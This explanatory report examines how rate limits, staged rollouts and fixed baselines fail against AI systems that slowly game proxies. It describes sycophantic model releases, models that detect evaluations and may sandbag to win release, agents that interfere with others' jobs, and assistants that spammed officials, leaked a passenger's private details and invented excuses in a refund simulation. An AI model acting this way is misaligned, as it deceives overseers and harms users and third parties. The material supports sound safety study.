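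4. **Waiting time.** It waits long enough for harm to show up. If customers take two weeks to notice a wrong charge, a one-week wait will miss it.
5. **Expansion.** If every measure stays within its limit, the company moves on to 10% of users, then perhaps 50%, then everyone, and repeats the checks each time.
6. **Rollback.** If a measure crosses its limit, the company puts everyone back on the old version, which it has kept ready to run.

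A team that picks its stop measures after seeing the results can usually find a reason to carry on.

### What the exposed share limits

Let H be the most harm the new version could do in a day if everyone used it. If the company exposes a share s₁ of its users for d₁ days, then s₂ for d₂ days, and so on until it rolls back, then

total harm ≤ H × (s₁ × d₁ + s₂ × d₂ + …)

Suppose the shop spends a week at 1% and then a week at 10%. If it finds the fault at the end of the first week, it has lost at most $1,260. If it finds the fault a week later, the loss is $13,860. Two weeks with the program on every order would have cost $252,000.

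Separate software decides which users get which version, so a model can't widen its own audience, no matter how fast it learns. The decision to expand is less secure because it depends on what the company measures. If gamed work passes every check, the new version reaches all users and the limit returns to H a day.

The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This assumption fails for anything that spreads, such as a computer worm, and for anything that lets one user hurt many other people. A rollback stops new harm but doesn't undo harm already done, such as the leak of a customer's address.

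### How many users a check needs

A small first group limits harm, but it also makes harm harder to see. Results vary from user to user for reasons unrelated to the release, and in a small group this noise can hide a real decline. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

users per group ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the outcome between users and δ is the smallest drop the company wants to detect.

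The 16 comes from two choices. The company wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop of δ, and it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference, up or down, where none exists. To meet both, δ must be about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between the two group averages. With n users per group, the standard error is √(2σ²/n). Setting δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which rounds to 16σ²/δ².

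For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, such as whether a customer's problem was solved, σ² is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule becomes 4/δ².

| Drop to detect | Users per group | Extra failures in the exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 40 |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 400 |
| 0.1 points | 4 million | 4,000 |

The medical statisticians Gladstone and Vach (2014) calculate in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* that a trial needs 538 patients per group for a 90% chance of telling a 60% response rate from a 50% one. The rule gives 525, close to that, when its 16 is raised to about 21 for a 90% chance.

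The last column of the table is the number of users in the first group for whom the new version fails but the old one would have worked. This number rises as the drop gets smaller, because a drop one tenth the size does a tenth of the harm to each user, but the company has to expose a hundred times as many users to detect it.

Few companies can run the largest of these tests. A firm with 100,000 customers could put half of them on each version and still not reliably detect a drop of less than about 0.9 points. Suppose a company checks every release on 40,000 users per group, and each release lowers the success rate by 0.1 points. The check will flag each release about 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a harmless release. On average, about 48 of every 50 such releases will pass, lowering the success rate by 4.8 points in total. Like a memoryless tripwire, the check misses this cumulative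 loss because it compares each version only with the one before.

Adding more stop measures causes more false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless releases would trigger at least one. Teams that keep stopping harmless releases will be tempted to loosen the limits, which would let small drops pass even more easily.

A small first group can also miss rare harms. If a new version seriously harms one user in 100,000, a first group of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a case, while a release to 500 million users would harm about 5,000 of them.

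### Biocreep

Medical researchers call the slow decline that can result "biocreep." When a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one, researchers may only need to show, in a non-inferiority trial, that it is not worse by more than a preset margin. If the new drug passes, it can become the standard for the next trial. Suppose the first drug cures 80% of patients and each successor's cure rate is 3 percentage points lower. The fifth successor cures 65%, though every drug was close to the one before. Members of the US Congress were worried enough about biocreep that the Government Accountability Office examined how the country's drug regulator uses such trials.

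A non-inferiority trial is stricter than the usual software check because a drug fails if the trial has too few patients to rule out a large loss. A software release passes unless the data show a drop, so testing it on too few users makes passing easier.

Gladstone and Vach asked how well the margins protect patients. They collected 174 trials from two trial registers and four leading medical journals. In those with a yes-or-no outcome, the median margin was 10 percentage points. For each trial, they simulated 10,000 others with the same size and margin, and drew the new treatment's true effect from a bell curve. Among the treatments that passed, they calculated the share that were really worse than the standard, which they call the likelihood of degradation.

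The main scenario assumes that 69% of the treatments entering trials are worse than the standard. Under that assumption, the median likelihood of degradation was 56%, and it was above 50% for nearly two thirds of the trials. The trials screened out some bad treatments, so the average share of worse ones fell to 52% among those that passed. Margins tended to be tighter where more was at stake, and the median likelihood of degradation was 41% for trials that measured deaths and 58% for the rest.

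These are estimates of how often a single accepted treatment is worse, possibly by very little. Gladstone and Vach did not observe a chain of worsening drugs, and the 56% depends heavily on the assumed 69%. They concede that a more optimistic scenario may be closer to the truth, in which half of new treatments are worse and, on average, 36% of accepted ones are. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, had already found that new treatments did slightly better on average in 63 registered trials, and concluded that biocreep "is not imminent, at least on average".

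The danger grows when patients in a trial switch to the other group's treatment. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, simulated a chain of four treatments that were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. When every patient kept to the assigned treatment, even the first had only a 2% chance of acceptance. When 30% of each group switched, the last, 40% less effective than the original, had a 7% chance of becoming the standard.

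Users can switch between versions too, for instance by having the new one at work and the old one at home. If 30% of each group effectively gets the other version, a 1-point drop shows up as a 0.4-point drop, and the company needs 250,000 users per group instead of 40,000 to detect it.

Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) warn in *A victim of its own progress* that biocreep is a current risk among a new class of migraine drugs. They want margins tied to the original comparisons with a placebo, which would give the chain a fixed reference point.

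Biocreep may be a milder problem in medicine than in a company that optimizes a proxy. Drug developers are trying to find treatments that work, and some of their new drugs are better than the old ones, so gains and losses partly cancel. If 50 releases each move the success rate by 0.1 points in a random direction, the total change will typically be about 0.7 points. If an optimizer exploits the same unmeasured shortcut in every release, the changes all go in the same direction and add up to 5 points.

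### A release that users liked

Adding users to a staged rollout won't help if the measure used to decide whether to stop it is the proxy being gamed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

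OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, and for this update it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often like agreeable answers. The company believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

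Before launch, the model went through automated tests, safety checks and hands-on sessions with experts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the experts' concerns and launched the model.

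OpenAI had trained the model to please users and then tested it by measuring whether they were pleased, so a larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. The overgenerous customer-service agent would pass a test based on customer ratings for the same reason.

A longer test might have helped, because users who enjoy flattery at first may come to regret it after a month. In its first statement on the episode, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

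The full release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

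OpenAI responded fairly quickly, but it had expanded access from a small test group to everyone in about a day. If it had stopped at 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have had the flattering model instead of up to 500 million. Five million users would probably still have been enough for complaints to reach the company, though a smaller outcry would have been easier to dismiss. The rollback restored the old model but could not undo what people had done on the new one's advice.

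OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to let expert judgement block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to try an extra phase with volunteers in some cases. Expert judgement is slower and harder to defend than a numerical result, but this model had not been trained to score well on it.

### Choosing the first users by trust

When a model's danger comes from a few users, a random 1% is the wrong group to start with. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. A random sample of the public would have included some criminals, who could have used the model to attack people outside the sample.

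In April 2026 Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. It called the programme Project Glasswing, and wider access was to depend on how the programme went. Zvi's *Claude Mythos* describes the model as the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether.

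This kind of first stage gives defenders extra time, which a random one would not, but it is a weaker test. Security firms trying to fix software reveal little about what the public, including criminals, would do with the model, so this stage lacks the comparison that justifies expanding an ordinary rollout.

Anthropic dealt with this by changing the product before it widened access. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the general public. Classifiers look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and the development of advanced AI models, and send them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* estimates that about 5% of ordinary queries trigger them, most of them harmless. Users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which can help it trace misuse that the classifiers miss.

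False alarms on 5% of queries are a nuisance, but Zvi argues that the realistic alternative was to give the public Opus 4.8 for every query. That seems right if the safeguards work. Once anyone can sign up, the share of users with access no longer limits the harm, so the classifiers have to. Unlike a cap on the number of users, classifiers can fail against an attacker who learns how to word a request.

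### Models that suspect a test

Every expansion relies on the model treating later users as it treated earlier ones. It may not do so if it can tell when it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. The figure comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the same research, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the finding, concludes that many of the properties that let overseers monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

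Models sometimes seem to behave differently when they wonder whether they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and tested only one change of wording, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

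Larger experiments at OpenAI suggest the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10 to 37 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings.

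The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, so that ignoring the warning might look like the right answer, it succeeded only 23% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen also told models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for, rightly or wrongly, changed the results a lot.

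A test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, and overseers can't correct for that by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. The worst case for a rollout would be a model that behaves well in order to reach more users. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says that Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers a similar possibility, that a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

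Real users provide better evidence than a laboratory of how a model will behave. In the OpenAI study, models said they suspected a test in 57% to 84% of test cases but in only 5% to 23% of real ones, Infobae reports. This is a reason to draw the first group at random from ordinary users rather than invite testers, whose probing questions may reveal the test. The company should also keep the tools, instructions and visible monitoring the same at every stage, because a model could learn to recognise the early stages by any difference. If the model still behaves differently once everyone has it, the company will find out only if it keeps checking after the last expansion, ideally by comparing results with those from a small group still on the old version.

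## How small gamed gains add up inside every limit

The customer-service agent can cost the company more by overpaying slightly for a year than by overpaying wildly for two days. Suppose business has grown and the agent now settles 5,000 complaints a day that each deserve a credit of about $8. Customers who get slightly more leave better ratings, so the agent learns to give $10 and its ratings go up. The extra $2 per complaint costs the company $10,000 a day, which is 4% of the $250,000 daily ceiling. Over a year it comes to $3.65 million, more than seven times the $500,000 bound on sudden harm.

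All five mechanisms let this through. The number of credits hasn't changed, so neither the rate limit nor a tripwire that counts credits is triggered. A monthly budget big enough for busy months, perhaps $1.8 million, covers the $1.5 million the agent now spends. A tripwire on the daily total could catch a sudden jump, but if the company uses last week as the baseline and the overpayment grows by 4 cents a week, the daily total rises by only $200 each week, or about half a percent. The sandbox has to allow credits because granting them is the agent's job. In a staged rollout judged by ratings, the more generous version would win.

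A steady loss at a share f of the daily ceiling overtakes the bound on sudden harm after

response time ÷ f

days. With a response time of two days and a loss at 4% of the ceiling, that takes 50 days. The bound itself is still correct, but it describes harm that someone stops after two days, and nobody is stopping this.

The $2 may not even be wasted, because grateful customers might come back and spend more. To find out, the company would have to track their spending for months, and a rising rating gives it no reason to try.

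### Low-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI system's decisions, and only the average over a long period matters. He proposes solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, in this setting first and dealing with sudden catastrophes separately. His formal version uses four quantities:

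- **T** is the number of decisions.
- **ρ** (rho) is the most that a single decision can change the expected outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards.
- **k** is the delay, counted in decisions, before a model retrained on the latest data takes over.
- **Regret** is how much worse things turn out than if an aligned model of similar ability had made every decision.

The goal is to keep regret within O(ρk√T), which means at most some constant times ρ × k × √T.

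The credit agent gives a feel for the size of this. Count each day's credits as one decision, so that ρ is $250,000, and let the company retrain with a two-day delay. Then ρk is $500,000, the same product of maximum harm and delay that bounds sudden harm. Speed-independent safeguards can therefore help to make a setting low-stakes, since a cap lowers ρ. With the constant set to 1, the goal compares with the steady overpayment as follows:

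| Days | Regret the goal allows | Allowed average per day | Loss from the extra $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | $9.6 million | $26,000 | $3.65 million |
| 2,500 | $25 million | $10,000 | $25 million |
| 10,000 | $50 million | $5,000 | $100 million |

The goal allows large early mistakes, but the average mistake it allows keeps falling towards zero. An agent that kept overpaying by $2 would miss the goal after about seven years, so a system that meets it must eventually stop doing so.

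Christiano's argument that retraining can achieve this goes step by step. Let U(t, y) be the expected outcome if the system gives output y at step t and behaves well from then on. Write y(t) for the actual output and y*(t) for the aligned model's output. Since U(t, y(t)) already assumes good behaviour from the next step,

U(t+1, y*(t+1)) = U(t, y(t))

Each step's shortfall begins where the previous one ended, so the total regret is the sum over all steps of

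U(t, y*(t)) − U(t, y(t))

If U is also the training score, that sum is the gap in training score between the actual model and the aligned one. For a model that keeps training on the cases it meets, standard theory shows that this gap grows at most on the order of √T when the training problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano treats a similar bound as a reasonable expectation rather than a theorem.

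The argument depends on training with the correct objective. If the company retrains on ratings instead, the same mathematics implies that the agent will get closer to the highest possible ratings, and it will overpay more reliably. More data and faster retraining then make things worse. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute U exactly, partly because it may take years to learn whether a decision was good. He isolates the low-stakes case because finding a good objective is the hard part that remains.

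Christiano also warns against taking comfort from the name. He argues that a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days can still deteriorate piece by piece if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing. Perfect rate limits, budgets and staged rollouts would create a world much like this.

### Is the low-stakes problem already solved?

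One reader of Christiano's proposal has since argued that existing training techniques are good enough to treat the low-stakes setting as largely solved, even without a formal proof. In this reader's view, the remaining danger is an AI that deceives its overseers and then changes the world abruptly.

A system can drift from what its owners want even when its individual decisions hardly matter and engineers retrain it regularly. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes one that was meant to provide relevant, useful content but learned from clicks and other quick reactions. Clicks rose, the standard accuracy measure held steady and no infrastructure alarm went off. Meanwhile, session quality, user retention and trust declined as the system favoured sensational and repetitive items. Users' reactions to those items became the next round's training data, so each retraining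 strengthened the pattern. The team took several weeks to detect the problem.

This account comes from one practitioner, who doesn't name the company or give figures for the decline. A defender of the "solved" view could also fairly object that clicks are a crude objective and that the team did notice within weeks. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update was also a failure of the objective, and it came from a leading developer with far better techniques.

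The claim is most plausible where overseers can check results easily and soon, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It has little support where overseers can't tell a good result from a merely pleasing one for months.

### Drift below every line

Limits can remove large exploits while leaving small ones whose costs add up. For example, training might find 1,000 ways to raise ratings at the company's expense, and a tripwire might catch the 50 that each cost more than $1,000 a day. If the other 950 cost $10 a day each, the company still loses $9,500 a day, and none of them triggers the tripwire. This can happen even if the optimizer has no information about the tripwire.

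Averages can also hide drift. In another of Pandey's cases, a recommendation system with good test results began to show people very repetitive content. Visits became shallower and more people gave up scrolling, but the click rate stayed flat. The engineers confirmed the cause after one to two weeks, when they measured how varied the recommendations were. Their accuracy measures could not show what one person saw over many visits, because they scored each recommendation separately or averaged across users.

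### Losses spread over many agents

Each agent can stay within its limits while the group does badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving several people with a team that gave each person a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where people's requests competed for something scarce.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed their fixes merged before a deadline and had only one or two machines to test them. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. The agents in each team could message one another.

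| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging fixes, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen and routine patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The computing setting had a budget and a cap on use per minute. These limited how much the agents could spend, but not how much of it they wasted. Larger teams tended to score lower, and their scores were worse when more of the budget went to jobs that never finished.

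Many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in the 4-person scenario to 10% in the 16-person scenario. An inspector who checked the inactive agents one at a time would find no broken rules. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group score would have rewarded it.

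In the fourth setting, one person made a special request within a shared food order or booking. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent received it in time in only 47% to 67%.

Some of the remedies were simple. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95%, above the coordinator's. Separate agents therefore need not do worse. But someone has to notice the shared loss and have the authority to change the rules, and agents that meet by chance on the open internet may have no such person.

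The runs were short, and the agents were pursuing their users' requests rather than gaming a score. The experiment is good evidence that checks on single agents can miss a group's losses, but it doesn't measure how such losses build up over months.

### Harm in a unit that no limit counts

A cap on an AI's spending doesn't limit how much of other people's time it takes up. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports a simulation by Vals AI in which six AI assistants tried to get a refund for a cancelled train. The passenger had missed the claims deadline by a week and told the assistants to do whatever it took.

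Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to one member of parliament's office. Fable 5.1 found details of the passenger's ill mother in a confidential email and passed them to five organisations. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the passenger could not complete the bank's identity checks. The six assistants sent banks 152 messages without recovering any money.

A budget that tracks spending in pounds would record almost none of this. If each of Grok's messages took someone five minutes to handle, together they took up nearly 16 hours of other people's time over a £350 ticket. Ten thousand customers with equally persistent assistants would take up about 156,000 hours, or about 78 working years. Each assistant would still average fewer than 13 messages a day, which a rate limit designed to stop spam might well allow.

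Vals AI ran each model only once, and Opus 5.5 sent just eight messages in twelve simulated weeks, so the figures don't show how assistants usually behave. Still, a company can cap messages and disclosures only after someone has thought to count them. The people harmed often have no say in the company's limits.

### Gains that overseers welcome

Most alarms go off when a measurement gets worse, but gaming makes the measurement better, so it tends to look like an improvement. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gives the example of a police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. It could do so by preventing crime, but it could also hide its failures and suppress complaints, and both would count as success on its own figures.

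The same can happen in a conversation, where the person best placed to object may enjoy the result. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who reads only one will find nothing to flag. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming the same story.

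Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harm is hard to see. No single event draws attention to it. Its cause is uncertain, because a user's growing loneliness may be the reason they turn to the assistant rather than a result of using it. It is also hard to measure, since researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a time period, and an average may hide a group that is doing badly. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to underestimate slow harm "trajectory neglect".

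The evidence so far is thin and mixed. Social media research supports part of the mechanism, since people who received approval for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. For AI, Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which sycophantic assistants changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. They also cite a four-week trial that found no significant effects from the types of chatbot use it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the extra use may not have been the cause, because the trial did not assign it. Other research found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

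Li and colleagues present the full chain, from flattery to disclosure to manipulation, as a possibility to test. They do establish the narrower point that a clean record on individual replies is not evidence that years of use are safe.

### Systems that become costly to stop

A rate limit gives people time to halt the system, but halting gets more expensive as people come to depend on it. When the company first installs its agent, the old complaints staff are still there and can take over the same afternoon. Two years later they have left. Handling 5,000 complaints a day at ten minutes each would take about 104 full-time clerks and cost nearly $21,000 a day at $25 an hour.

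The overpayment costs $10,000 a day. If the only choice were between the agent and the clerks, the company would keep the agent even after discovering the problem. It could still switch the agent off, but doing so no longer makes business sense. In practice, the company would try to repair the agent while it runs, which means revising the metric again.

Christiano describes an extreme form of this in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast. He says that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done. Almost everyone doing anything, counting the AI systems, would also oppose undoing the delegation, he says.

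No AI system has yet reached the stage Christiano describes, but ordinary staffing decisions could lead people to mount opposition on a smaller scale much sooner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects that employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others whose income depends on the technology could form a political bloc to defend it. He also warns of lock-in, in which sunk costs and organisational routines make an early choice hard to reverse.

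### Limits loosened because nothing seems wrong

Customers complain when a limit makes the system refuse them, but the losses it prevents are harder to see because they never happen. Someone who has to weigh the two each month will therefore tend to loosen the limit. If a manager raises the $250,000 ceiling by 10% each time it turns away deserving customers, each increase will look reasonable, but twelve of them bring the ceiling to about $785,000 and raise the bound over a two-day response from $500,000 to nearly $1.6 million.

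Slow gaming can also raise the limits themselves. Without the overpayment, the agent would spend $1.2 million a month, and a budget with a 20% margin would be $1.44 million. If the company adds the same margin to the $1.5 million the agent spends, the budget becomes $1.8 million. The extra $360,000 is the $300,000 overpayment plus a 20% margin on it.

Good safeguards may make this worse. Christiano suggests that if people deal well with small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones to warn them before a very large one. This is conjecture, but limits have been loosened in practice. For example, some US brokers made "temporary" increases in trading thresholds that never expired.

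### Forecasts of slow failure across society

*What failure looks like* takes these mechanisms much further. Trial and error already works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, and much less well for goals such as helping the voter decide well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, with companies raising profits and officials raising approval by methods that increasingly fail to deliver what those numbers were meant to measure.

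For a while, people will spot the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. Christiano expects this to stop working once the economy is too complex for people to follow, because the repair work will depend on AI systems that pursue measurable goals. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People may really be getting richer, and a country that slows down could fall behind its rivals. In a second part of the forecast, some AI systems seek influence and behave well until a crisis, when many fail at once.

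Christiano wrote this in 2019 as a forecast, without data. The early stage resembles what has happened since, as overseers keep finding gaming and patching it. Nobody has observed the later stage, in which the combined effect of millions of optimizers defeats attempts at reform.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does the work better, that reason weakens, and employers and officials who keep people involved will lose out to those who use AI instead.

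When one institution fails, the usual remedy is to use another against it, as when voters make the state regulate companies. The argument is that this remedy weakens too, because the pressure in each area spreads to the others, even if no individual AI system seeks power or breaks a limit. Historians can examine the claim about why institutions have served people, but the claim that AI will remove that reason and that nothing will replace it is a forecast.

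### Whether people would correct it in time

The essay *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues that people apply new methods too widely and then quickly notice where they fail. Its example is an earlier advance in optimization. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig developed a powerful method for finding the best solution to certain kinds of problem, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. He made a few more attempts, then gave up on planning his diet this way and ate sensibly.

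That is a good answer to absurd results, but it's less convincing for the extra $2, since a diet with slightly too much salt would have been served.

There is some evidence that companies do pull back. In a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, described in ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The figure was 81% among those who called their safeguards fully mature, perhaps because better monitoring finds more faults. The survey's sponsor, Sinch, sells communications services. The leading reasons for stopping were exposed customer data and false or embarrassing answers. Those are faults people can identify, so the survey provides little evidence of how companies respond to slow drift, but it suggests that most can still do without their agents.

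Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the most detailed case that people could correct a gradual loss of control. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but people could study a gradual loss as it happened and get help from powerful AI. Even if nobody earned wages, people would keep much of their economic power, because owners of companies and other assets would receive the income from them and governments could tax AI systems' earnings.

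Davidson also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of them would be working on alignment while the problem developed, so they would probably either solve it or turn out to be misaligned enough to pose the more familiar danger of seizing power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a misalignment catastrophe or an extreme concentration of power.

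Concentrated influence is a large exception. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence while a small group of owners and officials kept theirs, and that group would have less reason to correct a system that served them. Defenders of the disempowerment argument add that calling a government's AI "aligned" doesn't specify whom it obeys. If it obeys the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship without any technical fault.

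Jedlička criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios society is passive, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 to the screenwriters who went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks it more likely that some countries will restrict AI and others won't, with serious conflict along the way. The history shows that people resist, but it is weaker evidence that resistance succeeds, since Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived.

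The two sides disagree mostly about timing. Correction works if people recognise the harm while stopping is still practical, and fails if dependence grows faster than understanding. Davidson also sketches how it could fail because too few people want the information needed to correct course, even though it is available throughout. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies compete for customers who prefer flattering assistants to truthful ones. Most people come to resent warnings as attacks on their way of life, and they ignore careful studies showing that their own assistants mislead them about the future.

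## Measuring change from a fixed starting point

An alarm that compares each week with recent ones will miss the customer-service agent's overpayment, which grows by only 4 cents per credit each week. Over 50 weeks, though, the company's daily spending on credits rises by 25%, from $40,000 to $50,000.

A reference point is the past state against which someone measures a change. It can be fixed, or it can move forward with time.

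### How growth compounds under a moving reference

Suppose a limit lets a quantity grow by at most c over any w years. Each period of w years can end 1 + c times as high as it began, and the next period starts from that new level. Over T years, where T is a whole number of periods,

growth ≤ (1 + c)^(T/w) − 1

With c = 3%, the most the quantity can grow is:

| Years | Compared with 1 year ago | Compared with 2 years ago | Compared with 3 years ago | Compared with a fixed year |
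|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 6.1% | 3% |
| 12 | 42.6% | 19.4% | 12.6% | 3% |
| 30 | 142.7% | 55.8% | 34.4% | 3% |

Looking back further slows the growth, but given enough time the quantity can still reach any level.

A fixed reference limits how much the agent can overpay each day but not the total loss. If the company sets an alarm at 10% above the first week, the agent crosses it in week 21, after overpaying by $294,000. An agent that stopped at exactly 10% could keep overpaying by $4,000 a day, or $1.46 million a year. To limit that total, the company would also need a budget or a cumulative-sum test.

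### Medicare's cap on risk scores

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has faced this problem in a trial it has run since 2021, now called ACO REACH. In the trial, groups of doctors and hospitals take responsibility for the cost of their patients' care. Medicare sets each group a yearly spending target, and a group that spends less keeps some or all of the saving. Sicker patients cost more, so the target rises when a group's records show more illness.

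The risk score measures recorded illness and averages about 1.0 across the country. In an example from *ACO REACH and Kidney Care Choices Models PY2026 Risk Adjustment*, by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a 67-year-old woman scores 0.330 for her age and sex, 0.550 for inflammatory bowel disease and 0.514 for severe kidney disease. Her total of 1.394 means Medicare expects her care to cost 39% more than average. If her doctor had not recorded the bowel disease, she would score 0.844.

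Groups therefore gain by recording every diagnosis they can justify. CMS calls this "coding intensity" and says it isn't necessarily fraud, because doctors have some discretion over what to record. Recording more may also reflect better care. The agency can't tell from a rising score whether patients are sicker or their records are more complete.

CMS first removes nationwide growth in scores by dividing each group's score by the national average for that year. That average rose by about 4% between 2019 and 2024. CMS then caps the change in a group's score from a reference year at 3% in either direction. At first the reference year moved forward with each payment year, but CMS later fixed it at 2022.

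The agency's own pages disagree about when this happened. CMS listed the fixed year among its changes for 2024, and the trade association for these groups had expected the same date in NAACOS's *ACO REACH Financial Changes Coming in 2023*. But CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2026 Model Update* dates it from 2025. The list of reference years explains why both dates are defensible:

| Payment year | Reference year used | Reference year if it had kept moving |
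|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2022 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 2023 | 2021 | 2021 |
| 2024 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 2025 | 2022 | 2023 |
| 2026 | 2022 | 2024 |

The fixed rule applied from 2024, but its results didn't differ from the old rule's until 2025.

By 2026 the difference can be large. Suppose a group's recorded score rises by 3% a year from 1.000 in 2022, reaching 1.126 in 2026. Under the moving rule, Medicare would compare that with the 2024 score of 1.061 and accept 1.093. Under the fixed rule, it would accept only 1.030. If a score of 1.0 corresponds to a target of $14,000 per patient, a group with 10,000 patients would have a total target $8.8 million a year higher under the moving rule.

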